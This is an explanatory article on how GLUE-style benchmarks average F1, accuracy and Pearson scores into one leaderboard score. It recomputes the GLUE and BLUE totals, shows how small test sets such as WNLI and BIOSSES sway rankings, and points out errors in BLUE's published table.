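# Averaging F1 and Pearson scores into one leaderboard position: how GLUE-style overall scores work and where they fail

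## How GLUE turns nine task scores into one

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed collection of problems with known answers on which researchers compare systems. Developers fit a system to one part of the collection, the training set, and measure it on another, the test set, whose answers the organisers often keep to themselves. The organisers then publish a leaderboard, which ranks the systems from best to worst. If there is only one task and one way of scoring it, they can rank the systems directly by score. But when there are several tasks, one system may be better at spotting paraphrases and another at judging grammar, so the organisers need a rule that turns each system's scores into a single position.

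*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) presents the General Language Understanding Evaluation, a benchmark of nine tasks in English. A system gets one number on each task, its task score, and a single number computed from all its task scores, its overall score. GLUE uses the plain average of the nine task scores as the overall score, which determines the system's position on the leaderboard. BLUE, a biomedical benchmark from 2019, followed GLUE and ranked systems by a mean of F1 and Pearson scores. The overall score is easy to compute, but the task scores that go into it come from several different formulas.

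### The metrics

Eight of GLUE's nine tasks are classification tasks, in which the system picks a label for each item, and in seven of these there are only two labels. Name one of the two classes "positive" and the other "negative". Every prediction is then a true positive (TP), a false positive (FP), a true negative (TN) or a false negative (FN), where "false" means that the system chose the wrong label. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, set out the usual formulas on these four counts:

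$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{TP+TN+FP+FN}$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

$$\text{Matthews} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

Accuracy is the share of right answers. Precision is the share of items the system labelled positive that are truly positive, and recall is the share of truly positive items that the system found. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. For example, a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1 give an F1 of 0.18, while their ordinary mean is 0.55. All four measures range from 0 to 1, while the Matthews correlation coefficient ranges from −1 (every answer wrong) to 1 (every answer right).

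These formulas can give very different scores for the same predictions. In an example from Chicco and Jurman, 91 of 100 patients are sick and 9 are healthy. A classifier labels 99 of them sick, 90 correctly and 9 wrongly, and labels one sick patient healthy. It identifies none of the healthy patients, yet its accuracy is 0.90 and its F1 is 0.95, while its Matthews correlation is −0.03. Part of the reason is that the formula for F1 leaves out true negatives, so failing on the negative class may lower the score only slightly when that class is small. This omission also means that swapping the names of the two classes changes F1 but not accuracy or Matthews correlation.

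The formulas imply that, for any system that makes at least one mistake, F1 is higher than accuracy exactly when true positives outnumber true negatives. F1 tends to be higher than accuracy on GLUE's news paraphrase task, where 68% of the pairs are positive, and is far lower than accuracy on its Quora paraphrase task, where 63% are negative.

The ninth task calls for a number instead of a label: how similar two sentences are in meaning. Here GLUE uses two correlations between the system's values $x_i$ and the human values $y_i$. The Pearson correlation is

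$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\frac{x_i-\bar{x}}{s_x}\right)\left(\frac{y_i-\bar{y}}{s_y}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of items, $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the means, and $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the standard deviations, each the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. The Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how nearly the points lie on a straight line. It doesn't depend on the scale of the values, so a system that always predicts exactly half the human rating still gets 1. The Spearman correlation is the same formula applied to ranks instead of values. When no two values are equal, it reduces to $1 - 6\sum d_i^2 / (n(n^2-1))$, where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of item $i$. Spearman is therefore 1 whenever the system puts the items in the right order, but Pearson can be lower. *Evaluation of surrogate measures of insulin sensitivity*,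 a medical paper, contains a data set in perfect order whose Pearson correlation is only 0.78. One or two outliers can also change Pearson substantially.

The Matthews correlation is the Pearson correlation between predicted and true labels when the two labels are coded as 0 and 1. Two of GLUE's nine tasks are therefore scored with correlations. The other seven use accuracy, and two of those also use F1. Leaderboards multiply every score by 100, which makes the results look alike, but guessing by coin toss scores 0 on Matthews and 50 on two-class accuracy, on average.

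### Nine tasks and a two-step average

Wang and colleagues built the benchmark entirely from existing data sets that researchers already regarded as interesting and difficult, converting some of them to a sentence-pair format. The resulting tasks vary greatly in size. The exact counts below come from the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning software library.

| Task | What the system must decide | Metric | Training items | Test items |
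|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | whether a sentence is acceptable English | Matthews | 8,551 | 1,063 |
| SST-2 | whether a sentence from a film review is positive | accuracy | 67,349 | 1,821 |
| MRPC | whether two sentences from the news mean the same | accuracy, F1 | 3,668 | 1,725 |
| QQP | whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same | accuracy, F1 | 363,846 | 390,965 |
| STS-B | how similar two sentences are, as a number | Pearson, Spearman | 5,749 | 1,379 |
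| MNLI | whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither | accuracy on two test sets | 392,702 | 19,643 |
| QNLI | whether a sentence contains the answer to a question | accuracy | 104,743 | 5,463 |
| RTE | whether one text entails another | accuracy | 2,490 | 3,000 |
| WNLI | whether a sentence still follows after a noun replaces its pronoun | accuracy | 635 | 146 |

MNLI has two test sets, one ("matched") from the same kinds of text as the training data and one ("mismatched") from different kinds.

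The scoring rule has two steps. First, for a task with several metrics, take their unweighted mean; this is the task score. Then take the unweighted mean of the nine task scores. If task $t$ has $m_t$ published figures $v_{t1}, \dots, v_{tm_t}$, the overall score is

$$S = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{t=1}^{9} s_t, \qquad s_t = \frac{1}{m_t}\sum_{j=1}^{m_t} v_{tj}$$

Take the best of the baselines, the reference systems that Wang and colleagues trained for the launch. It is a BiLSTM, a neural network that reads each sentence forwards and backwards, with an attention mechanism that relates the words of one sentence to those of the other. Its word representations come from ELMo, a pair of language models trained beforehand on a large body of text. This version is "multi-task": most of the network is common to all the tasks, with a separate small classifier for each. On MRPC it got an accuracy of 78.0 and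 an F1 of 84.4, hence a task score of 81.2. On QQP the figures were 84.3 and 63.1, hence 73.7. STS-B gave 74.2 and 72.3, hence 73.25, and MNLI 74.1 and 74.5, hence 74.3. With the five tasks that have one figure each, the sum is

$$33.6 + 90.4 + 81.2 + 73.7 + 73.25 + 74.3 + 79.8 + 58.9 + 65.1 = 630.25$$

and a ninth of that is 70.0, the published score.

The first step matters because averaging all 13 published figures directly would count the four tasks with two figures twice and the other five once. The weight of CoLA, the task with the lowest score here, would drop from a ninth to a thirteenth. The multi-task system's score would rise by 1.7 points to 71.7, but other systems' scores would rise by different amounts, which could change the ranking. The table compares the multi-task system with two others from the same paper. One has the same architecture but a separate network for each task.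 The other is GenSen, an existing model that turns each sentence into a vector, on top of which Wang and colleagues trained only small classifiers.

| | Multi-task, attention, ELMo | Single-task, attention, ELMo | GenSen |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 33.6 | 35.0 | 7.7 |
| SST-2 | 90.4 | 90.2 | 83.1 |
| MRPC | 81.2 | 74.5 | 79.8 |
| QQP | 73.7 | 76.3 | 71.35 |
| STS-B | 73.25 | 54.0 | 79.25 |
| MNLI | 74.3 | 76.8 | 71.35 |
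| QNLI | 79.8 | 76.7 | 78.6 |
| RTE | 58.9 | 50.4 | 59.2 |
| WNLI | 65.1 | 65.1 | 65.1 |
| Overall score, as published | 70.0 | 66.5 | 66.2 |
| Flat mean of the 13 figures | 71.7 | 67.7 | 69.0 |
| Mean weighted by test items | 73.7 | 76.0 | 71.3 |

The single-task system scores 0.3 points higher than GenSen under GLUE's rule but 1.3 points lower under the flat mean. GenSen gains because the flat mean counts its 25-point lead on STS-B twice and its 27-point deficit on CoLA only once. Both rules can be described as "the average of the results", so a reader who sees only that phrase can't tell which system ranks higher.

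### Why the average is macro

Wang and colleagues call their overall score a macro-average, which counts each task equally whatever its size. A micro-average instead pools all the test items and counts each item equally, so large tasks dominate.

The word "macro" also appears in macro-F1, which averages over the classes within one task so that rare classes count as much as common ones. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, found that researchers use two formulas for macro-F1. Most compute an F1 for each class and take the mean, while others average precision and recall over the classes and then compute one F1 from those two means. The results can differ by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Opitz also shows that micro-F1 equals accuracy when each item has exactly one label. Averaging over tasks is a separate step, but a benchmark can use both kinds of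 macro-average. In GLUE's successor, SuperGLUE, one of the eight tasks uses an F1 averaged over three classes, and the resulting task score then enters the average over tasks.

The choice between macro- and micro-averaging matters a great deal for GLUE because its test sets differ so much in size. Of the 425,205 items in the nine test sets, QQP supplies 390,965, or 92%, and WNLI supplies 0.03%. A strict micro-average isn't possible, since neither F1 nor a correlation has a value for a single item, but one can weight each task score by its number of test items, as in the last row of the table above. The resulting score mostly measures how well a system detects duplicate questions on Quora. The single-task system, which has the best QQP score of all the baselines, moves from 3.5 points behind the multi-task system to 2.3 points ahead. It still trails by 19 points on STS-B and 8.5 on RTE, but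 those gaps barely affect the weighted average.

Because GLUE weights its tasks equally, an item in a small test set affects the overall score more than an item in a large one. WNLI has 146 test items and QQP has 390,965, so one WNLI item carries about 2,700 times the weight of one QQP item. One more right answer on WNLI raises the task score by 0.68 points and the overall score by 0.08, so thirteen more raise the overall score by about one point. If accuracy were QQP's only metric, the same gain would require about 35,000 more right answers on that task.

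This did no harm in the 2018 test results because every system had the same WNLI score. No baseline beat the trivial strategy of always giving the more frequent answer, which is right for 95 of the 146 items. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced every model's WNLI predictions with that answer, giving each system a score of 65.1. This added the same 7.2 points to every total, so it couldn't affect the order.

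The development set, a separate batch of items with public answers that researchers use to tune their systems before submitting, shows what happens without the substitution. Its WNLI portion has 71 items, and some of their sentences also appear in the training set with the opposite label, so a system that memorises the training data gets those items wrong. The multi-task system with attention and ELMo got 16 of the 71 right, a score of 22.5, while its single-task counterpart got 40 right, a score of 56.3. Averaged over the other eight tasks, the multi-task system leads by 72.9 to 69.4. With WNLI included it trails by 67.3 to 67.9, so a difference of 24 answers in the smallest task turned a 3.5-point lead into a 0.6-point deficit.

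Wang and colleagues also used the macro-average during training. They ran each multi-task model three times, stopped each run when the macro-average on the development set no longer improved, and kept the run with the highest average.

### The reasons for one number and for equal weights

GLUE has a single overall score because Wang and colleagues wanted to measure general language understanding rather than skill at one data set. They wanted a benchmark on which a good result "should require a model to share substantial knowledge" across tasks, for instance through trained parameters. They didn't require sharing, so anyone could train nine separate models and submit the combined results, but they expected this approach to lose eventually because some tasks have little training data. On RTE, a model trained only on the task's 2,490 examples should do worse than one that has also learned about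 entailment from MNLI's 392,702.

The argument works only if the small tasks count. If tasks were weighted by their number of test items, a developer could neglect RTE and WNLI almost entirely, and the expected advantage of shared knowledge would affect only a small part of the total. The macro-average therefore fits the purpose, and in the comparison above the shared network does win under equal task weights and lose under item weights. This is a reason not to weight tasks by size, but it doesn't show that the weights should be equal. Giving RTE double weight would serve the same purpose, perhaps better.

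*SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), from the same group, was meant to provide "a simple, hard-to-game measure of progress" and again averaged scores within tasks and then across them. The group wrote that they lacked "a fair criterion" for weighting the tasks, so they counted each one equally. They didn't argue that judging the cause of an event is exactly as important as telling whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Equal weighting also means that no organiser can adjust the weights to favour a particular system. But the choice of tasks still skews the result. Four of GLUE's nine tasks are forms of natural language inference, the judgement of whether one text follows from another, so inference makes up four ninths of the overall score although nobody assigned it that weight.

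*The Natural Language Decathlon* (McCann, Keskar and colleagues, 2018) introduced another benchmark, which adds task scores instead of averaging them. It recasts ten tasks, including translation, summarisation and question answering, as questions about a text. Each task has a metric between 0 and 100, so the total, called the decaScore, lies between 0 and 1,000. McCann and colleagues say that adding the scores avoids the problems of weighing different metrics against one another.

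Adding task scores instead of averaging them still weights every metric equally, so a point of BLEU, which measures the overlap between a machine translation and a human one, offsets a point of accuracy in sentiment analysis. The sum also ranks systems in the same order as the mean if all systems have scores on the same $n$ tasks, because it is $n$ times the mean. McCann and colleagues published totals of 571.7, 562.7, 546.4, 533.8 and 473.6 for five multi-task systems. The first four correspond to means of 57.2, 56.3, 54.6 and 53.4. The last system's ten scores add up to 513.6, so either the total or one of the scores is wrong, but a mean of 51.4 still puts it last.

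Summing and averaging task scores can rank systems differently only when some systems lack a result. A sum counts a missing task as zero, while a mean over the completed tasks ignores it. GLUE accepts only systems with results on all nine tasks, so both methods give the same ranking.

The main difference between the two benchmarks is which systems may enter. McCann and colleagues gave no decaScore to a set of ten separately trained models because such a set has no mechanism for choosing the right model for a given question. Without this restriction, ten separate copies of their own architecture would have scored 586.1 in total, more than the 571.7 of the best single model that handles all ten tasks. Readers can't tell from a sum or a mean whether one system or ten produced the scores. Organisers who want to reward sharing across tasks must either require it, as McCann and colleagues did,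 or choose tasks on which it raises scores, as GLUE's designers tried to do.

### Thirteen months to human level

Sharing knowledge across tasks soon raised GLUE scores, mostly through pretraining, in which developers trained one large model on unlabelled text and then adapted it to each task. The best score at launch was 70.0. GPT, OpenAI's first model of this kind, reached 72.8, and Google's BERT reached about 80 later in 2018. By 24 May 2019 the highest score was 83.9.

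In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured human performance on GLUE to see how much room models had left to improve. They hired crowdworkers, gave them brief instructions and 20 practice examples per task, and had five of them answer each of 500 test items per task (145 for WNLI). They took the majority answer for the classification tasks and the mean rating for STS-B, which gave an overall score of 87.1. They considered this a conservative estimate because their workers weren't experts. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) disputes the reliability of human baselines of this kind.

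The crowdworkers were 3.2 points ahead of the best system, BigBird, which built on BERT. Their lead came from one task, WNLI, where they scored 95.9 and no system on the leaderboard had beaten the 65.1 earned by giving the same answer every time. That 30.8-point gap, divided by nine, is worth 3.4 points of overall score, slightly more than the whole lead. On the other eight tasks, BigBird and the crowdworkers were about level, averaging 86.2 and 85.9, though BigBird's QNLI score comes from a revised test set on which BERT gained 1.6 points. Among those eight, the crowdworkers did better by 8.5 points on RTE, and BigBird did better by 13 points of F1 on QQP. BigBird had learned QQP's labelling convention from 364,000 examples, while Nangia and Bowman found that convention hard to put into instructions.

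Within a few months, several groups found a way to generate additional training examples for WNLI, and the best accuracy rose from 65.1 to 90.4. That increase alone adds 2.8 points to the overall score. By early July 2019, little more than a year after GLUE became public, the highest overall score was 88.4, which is 1.3 points above the human estimate. The top system exceeded that estimate on four of the nine tasks. In the SuperGLUE paper, Wang and colleagues concluded that GLUE was no longer suitable for measuring progress towards its own goal.

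GLUE's creators did not conclude that machines understood English as well as people, because systems still trailed people on its separate diagnostic set. This set has about 1,100 handmade sentence pairs that test points such as double negation and the scope of "all" and "some". It is scored with a three-class version of the Matthews correlation and doesn't count toward the overall score. Systems had reached 0.42 on it, against 0.80 for human annotators, and did no better than chance on some kinds of sentence. SuperGLUE kept the diagnostic set, again outside the total. Its eight scored tasks were RTE and a reworked version of WNLI, the two hardest of the old tasks, plus six new ones. On these eight, the best BERT-based baseline scored 71.5 and people an estimated 89.8, using the same two-step average as before.

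## BLUE's total of F1 and Pearson scores, recomputed

Peng, Yan and Lu (2019), in *Transfer Learning in Biomedical Natural Language Processing*, adapted GLUE's idea to medicine. At the US National Institutes of Health, they assembled the Biomedical Language Understanding Evaluation (BLUE) from ten existing datasets so that groups training language models on medical text could compare them on the same tests. Their paper reports every task score and, for most datasets, the counts behind it, so anyone can redo the ranking by hand. Doing so shows that the top two systems are nearly tied and reveals two mistakes.

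### Ten datasets and one sentence

Six of the datasets come from biomedical literature, mostly abstracts in the PubMed database, and four from clinical notes written in hospitals.

| Dataset | What the system must do | Text | Metric | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedSTS | rate how similar two sentences are | clinical | Pearson | 318 |
| BIOSSES | rate how similar two sentences are | biomedical | Pearson | 20 |
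| BC5CDR-disease | find mentions of diseases | biomedical | F1 | 4,424 |
| BC5CDR-chemical | find mentions of chemicals | biomedical | F1 | 5,385 |
| ShARe/CLEFE | find mentions of disorders | clinical | F1 | 5,195 |
| DDI | classify interactions between drugs | biomedical | micro-F1 | 979 |
| ChemProt | classify interactions between chemicals and proteins | biomedical | micro-F1 | 3,458 |
| i2b2 2010 | classify relations between medical problems and treatments | clinical | F1 | 6,293 |
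| HoC | label abstracts with the hallmarks of cancer they discuss | biomedical | F1 | 315 |
| MedNLI | decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither | clinical | accuracy | 1,422 |

Three of the datasets test named entity recognition, the task of finding mentions of entities in text. A true positive requires the exact span of a mention, so a span that is one word too long counts as an error.

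Peng and colleagues rank systems by "a macro-average of F1-scores and Pearson scores", following GLUE and an earlier paper, *BioBERT*, by Jinhyuk Lee and colleagues. *BioBERT* is an odd precedent, since it summarizes its own entity-recognition results with a micro-averaged F1.

The next table gives the results. The ELMo system feeds ELMo's word representations into small networks, one for each task. BioBERT is a version of BERT that Lee's group had trained further on PubMed text. Peng and colleagues produced the other four systems by further training BERT Base and BERT Large, either on PubMed abstracts alone (P) or on those abstracts plus clinical notes from the MIMIC-III database (P+M). The last column lists the best earlier results they knew of in April 2019. These come from different systems, so the column has no printed total.

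| | ELMo | BioBERT | Base (P) | Base (P+M) | Large (P) | Large (P+M) | Best earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedSTS | 68.6 | 84.5 | 84.5 | 84.8 | 84.6 | 83.2 | 83.6 |
| BIOSSES | 60.2 | 82.7 | 89.3 | 91.6 | 86.3 | 75.1 | 84.8 |
| BC5CDR-disease | 83.9 | 85.9 | 86.6 | 85.4 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 84.1 |
| BC5CDR-chemical | 91.5 | 93.0 | 93.5 | 92.4 | 91.7 | 91.1 | 93.3 |
| ShARe/CLEFE | 75.6 | 72.8 | 75.4 | 77.1 | 72.7 | 74.4 | 70.0 |
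| DDI | 78.9 | 78.8 | 78.1 | 79.4 | 79.9 | 76.3 | 72.9 |
| ChemProt | 66.6 | 71.3 | 72.5 | 69.2 | 74.4 | 65.1 | 64.1 |
| i2b2 2010 | 71.2 | 72.2 | 74.4 | 76.4 | 73.3 | 73.9 | 73.7 |
| HoC | 80.0 | 82.9 | 85.3 | 83.1 | 87.3 | 85.3 | 81.5 |
| MedNLI | 71.4 | 80.5 | 82.2 | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.8 | 73.5 |
| Total, as printed | 78.8 | 80.5 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 81.5 | 79.2 | – |
| Mean of the ten, recomputed | 74.79 | 80.46 | 82.18 | 82.34 | 81.46 | 79.20 | 78.15 |

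Five of the six printed totals equal the plain mean of all ten rows. That mean includes MedNLI, which is scored by accuracy, although the rule mentions only F1 and Pearson scores. Peng and colleagues clearly counted MedNLI, because without it the total for Large (P+M) would be 78.7 instead of the printed 79.2. Micro-F1 equals accuracy on a single-label task such as MedNLI, which could justify the rule's wording, but the paper lists the metric as accuracy and doesn't make that argument.

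### A lead of 0.16 points

The choice of datasets affects first place. Over all ten, Base (P+M) beats Base (P) by 82.34 to 82.18. Over the nine that the literal rule covers, it loses by 82.16 to 82.18. The task scores are given to one decimal, so rounding alone could shift the difference between two such means by up to 0.1 points. The 0.02-point gap on nine datasets is well within that range, so the two systems are level there.

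Base (P+M) leads Base (P) by a total of 1.6 points over the ten datasets. It leads by more than that on BIOSSES (2.3 points), i2b2 (2.0), MedNLI (1.8) and ShARe/CLEFE (1.7), so removing any one of these datasets puts Base (P) first.

Researchers do drop datasets from BLUE, because some of the clinical ones are hard to obtain. *BioMistral-NLU* (2024), which tests a medical language model on BLUE, leaves out ShARe/CLEFE and MedSTS as inaccessible. On the remaining eight datasets, Base (P) would lead Base (P+M) by 82.74 to 82.69. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Task Learning on BERT for Biomedical Text Mining* (Peng, Chen and Lu, 2020), a follow-up co-written by two of BLUE's three creators, leaves out BIOSSES and HoC instead. On those eight datasets, Base (P+M) would stay ahead on the 2019 scores, by 81.09 to 80.90.

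The results are much clearer when the datasets are split by type of text. Base (P+M), the model also trained on clinical notes, wins on all four clinical datasets and averages 80.6 on them, against 79.1 for Base (P). On the six biomedical datasets it averages 83.5, behind both Base (P) at 84.2 and Large (P) at 83.7. The extra training improved scores on clinical text and, if anything, lowered them on biomedical text. These effects nearly cancel in the total, leaving Base (P+M) ahead by 0.16, and a different mix of clinical and biomedical datasets could reverse that lead.

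Peng and colleagues noticed part of this. They wrote that Base (P+M) was only slightly better overall than Base (P) and stressed its advantage on clinical text. In the 2020 follow-up, they reported the main results as two separate averages, one clinical and one biomedical. They also included a table averaging all eight datasets, found those results "confusing", and suggested training separate networks for the two kinds of text.

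### Twenty sentence pairs

BIOSSES has by far the smallest test set. Peng and colleagues randomly divided its 100 sentence pairs into 64 for training, 16 for development and 20 for testing. (In their discussion they give the test set as 16 pairs, apparently confusing it with the development set.) The 20 test pairs are 0.07% of BLUE's test items but determine a tenth of the total.

A correlation computed on 20 pairs is imprecise, and a standard method due to the statistician Ronald Fisher shows by how much. The sampling error of a correlation $r$ is lopsided, because $r$ can't exceed 1, so Fisher's method first converts it to a scale on which the error is roughly symmetric:

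$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error of } z \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For Base (P+M), $r = 0.916$ and $n = 20$, so $z = 1.564$ and the standard error is $1/\sqrt{17} = 0.243$. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of $z$, from 1.088 to 2.039, which converts back to correlations of 0.80 to 0.97.

This interval spans 17 points on BIOSSES, or 1.7 points of the total after division by ten, which is about ten times the gap between the top two systems. If the other scores stayed the same, Base (P+M) would have a total of 81.1 at the bottom of the interval, which is third place, and 82.9 at the top. On MedSTS, which has 318 test pairs, the same calculation for Base (P+M)'s score of 84.8 gives an interval from 0.81 to 0.88, which is 0.6 points of the total.

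The interval assumes that the test pairs are a random sample from a roughly normal population, and it applies to a single system. Two systems tested on the same 20 pairs will tend to make errors on the same pairs, so the difference between them may vary less than either score. Still, the 2.3 points between Base (P+M) and Base (P) come to only 0.13 on Fisher's scale, about half a standard error, and so small a difference would be reliable only if the two systems made very similar errors.

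Fine-tuning, the last stage of training on a particular task, adds noise beyond that from the test pairs. It involves random choices, which can change the result considerably on a dataset with 64 training pairs. Peng and colleagues reported that all their BERT models were unstable on BIOSSES. They ran each model several times, kept the run that did best on the 16 development pairs, and scored it on the 20 test pairs. They mentioned averaging over several runs as an alternative.

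In *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing*, Gu, Tinn and colleagues (2021) later averaged scores over ten runs, using the same division of BIOSSES. They tested the public release of Peng's model trained on PubMed and MIMIC-III, by then called BlueBERT, and it averaged 85.4, compared with 91.6 in BLUE's table. The two groups' fine-tuning procedures also differ in other ways, so selection of the best run may not explain the whole drop. But a 6.2-point drop on BIOSSES lowers BLUE's total by 0.6 points, nearly four times the lead of Base (P+M) over Base (P). Nobody has published a ten-run average for Base (P) under the same conditions, so the corrected order of the two models is unknown.

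BIOSSES also affects larger gaps in the table. Base (P+M) beats Large (P+M) by 3.1 points overall, and more than half of that comes from BIOSSES, where Large (P+M) scored only 75.1. Peng and colleagues found it surprising that their Base models did better than their Large ones, but that result depends partly on these 20 BIOSSES pairs.

### Two errors behind the totals

ELMo's printed total is 78.8, but its ten scores add up to 747.9, which gives a mean of 74.8. The most likely cause is a mistyped digit. ELMo ranks last either way, but the error makes it look only 0.4 points worse than Large (P+M) when the true gap is 4.4. It also makes ELMo look slightly better than the collection of earlier results, whose mean is 78.15, when it is more than three points worse.

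The other error is in the ShARe/CLEFE row. An appendix to the paper gives precision, recall and F1 for each system on this dataset, and the BERT entries in the main table match the recall column.

| ShARe/CLEFE | Precision | Recall | F1 | Main table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier | 79.7 | 71.3 | 75.3 | 70.0 |
| ELMo | 77.9 | 73.4 | 75.6 | 75.6 |
| BioBERT | 79.2 | 72.8 | 75.9 | 72.8 |
| Base (P) | 80.0 | 75.4 | 77.6 | 75.4 |
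| Base (P+M) | 81.3 | 77.1 | 79.2 | 77.1 |
| Large (P) | 73.0 | 72.7 | 72.8 | 72.7 |
| Large (P+M) | 73.2 | 74.4 | 73.8 | 74.4 |

ELMo's entry is a true F1, so the row compares one system's F1 with five others' recall. ELMo beats BioBERT by 2.8 points in the main table but trails it by 0.3 when both are scored on F1. The main table's figure for the best earlier system, 70.0, matches no figure in the appendix. If the appendix's 75.3 replaces it, both Large models fall below the earlier best instead of beating it by 2.7 and 4.4 points.

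Replacing recall with F1 raises Base (P+M) to 82.55 and Base (P) to 82.40. The six systems stay in the same order, and removing any one of the same four datasets still puts Base (P) first. The two errors remained in print partly because the totals look plausible. A two-point error in one of ten scores shifts their average by only 0.2, so a reader who checks only the ranking has no reason to suspect a mistake.

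The recall figures affected the 2020 follow-up more. Peng and colleagues compared their earlier models with new ones trained on several tasks together, and carried over the recall figure of 0.771 as the old clinical model's F1 on ShARe/CLEFE. The best new model scored 0.831, a gain of six points, the largest on any clinical dataset. With the true F1 of 0.792 as the baseline, the gain is 3.9 points, and the clinical average improves by 0.8 points instead of 1.3.

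The follow-up also lists lower DDI scores for the two Base models, 73.9 and 76.0 instead of 78.1 and 79.4, while their other seven scores are unchanged. A new metric probably explains the drop. According to SourcePulse's *BLUE_Benchmark by ncbi-nlp*, a summary of the benchmark's code repository, BLUE switched DDI from micro-F1 to macro-F1 in August 2019. If so, totals from before and after that month aren't comparable, even when a model's answers are the same.

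### BLURB's average by task type

Gu and colleagues at Microsoft Research designed a successor called BLURB (Biomedical Language Understanding and Reasoning Benchmark), which Microsoft released in August 2020. They objected that BLUE had no question answering and, more importantly, mixed literature with clinical notes. BLURB covers only PubMed-based tasks. It has 13 datasets, including BIOSSES and five others from BLUE.

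They also changed the average. Five of the 13 datasets are for named entity recognition, simply because many such datasets exist, and a plain mean would give this one skill 38% of the score. GLUE has the same problem with inference, which fills four of its nine places. Gu and colleagues worried that a plain mean "may place undue emphasis on simpler tasks such as NER", their abbreviation for entity recognition. They therefore average the datasets within each task type and then average the types. If $K$ is the number of types and type $k$ contains the set $D_k$ of datasets, the score is

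$$S = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|D_k|}\sum_{t\in D_k} s_t$$

BLURB has six task types. Gu and colleagues' own model, PubMedBERT, averages 86.08 on entity recognition, 81.19 on relation extraction (three datasets) and 71.70 on question answering (two datasets). On the other three types, which have one dataset each, it scores 73.38 for extracting the elements of clinical trials, 92.30 for sentence similarity and 82.32 for document classification. The mean of these six numbers is 81.16, the published BLURB score.

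Applied to BLUE's printed scores, the rule gives five types and changes little. The next table compares it with the other ways of averaging.

| | ELMo | BioBERT | Base (P) | Base (P+M) | Large (P) | Large (P+M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten datasets | 74.79 | 80.46 | 82.18 | 82.34 | 81.46 | 79.20 |
| Without MedNLI | 75.17 | 80.46 | 82.18 | 82.16 | 81.46 | 78.69 |
| All ten, true F1 for ShARe/CLEFE | 74.79 | 80.77 | 82.40 | 82.55 | 81.47 | 79.14 |
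| By task type, as in BLURB | 74.34 | 81.00 | 82.91 | 83.05 | 82.51 | 80.62 |
| Six biomedical datasets | 76.85 | 82.43 | 84.22 | 83.52 | 83.75 | 79.45 |
| Four clinical datasets | 71.70 | 77.50 | 79.13 | 80.58 | 78.03 | 78.83 |

Grouping by type doubles the weight of HoC and MedNLI because each is the only dataset of its type. Base (P) scores 2.2 points higher on HoC and Base (P+M) scores 1.8 points higher on MedNLI, so the two changes almost cancel out. BIOSSES keeps its weight of a tenth because it shares its type with MedSTS.

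Gu and colleagues left MedSTS out of BLURB because it is clinical, so BIOSSES is the only sentence-similarity dataset, and its 20 test pairs determine a sixth of the overall score. Each of the five entity-recognition datasets counts for a thirtieth, including one with 8,662 test mentions. Averaging within each task type first keeps types with many datasets from dominating the score, but it gives the most weight to any dataset that is the only one of its type, however small.

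In BLURB's first results table, ClinicalBERT, a model trained further on hospital notes, scores 77.29 and BlueBERT scores 76.27. BIOSSES accounts for 0.975 of that 1.02-point lead. Averaged over the other five task types, the two models are practically tied at 74.50 and 74.45, and ClinicalBERT drops from fifth to eighth of nine, behind RoBERTa and both versions of BERT, none of which had any biomedical pretraining. Gu and colleagues used ten-run averages, which reduce the noise from fine-tuning but can't make up for BIOSSES's test set of only 20 pairs.

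### Biomedical benchmarks since BLURB

*CBLUE* (2021), a Chinese benchmark with eight tasks, avoids the problem of BIOSSES by design. Its sentence-similarity test has 10,000 pairs and treats similarity as a choice between labels, so it uses macro-F1 instead of a Pearson correlation.

Other groups kept BLURB's rule and applied it to large language models. *An extensive benchmark study on biomedical text generation and mining with ChatGPT*, from 2023, repeats the warning that a plain average across all tasks may be biased. In *Evaluation of Large Language Model Performance on the Biomedical Language Understanding*, Garber, Feng and colleagues (2024) report a BLURB score of 64.6 for GPT-4, the best of the nine models they tested with prompts. PubMedBERT, a much smaller model fine-tuned on every dataset, scored 81.16. Despite their far lower overall scores, nearly half of the prompted models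 beat the best result on BLURB's leaderboard for PubMedQA, a dataset of research questions and one of BLURB's two question-answering datasets.

The plain average is also still in use. Zhiyong Lu, BLUE's senior author, co-wrote *Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which takes the mean of 12 scores. It uses F1 for entity recognition, relation extraction and document classification, accuracy for question answering, and ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference text, for summarisation and simplification. Each of these six applications has two datasets, so the plain mean and BLURB's rule give the same number. Organisers who can choose their datasets freely can likewise include the same number for each task type, so that no type counts for more because it has more datasets.

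*BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger benchmark, with 87 clinical tasks in nine languages. It doesn't group the tasks, and its overall score is the average of every task's main metric. English has 35 of the tasks and Norwegian three, so English counts nearly twelve times as much. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) uses the same 87 datasets and also takes a macro-average, which combines accuracy on classification tasks with ROUGE on summaries.

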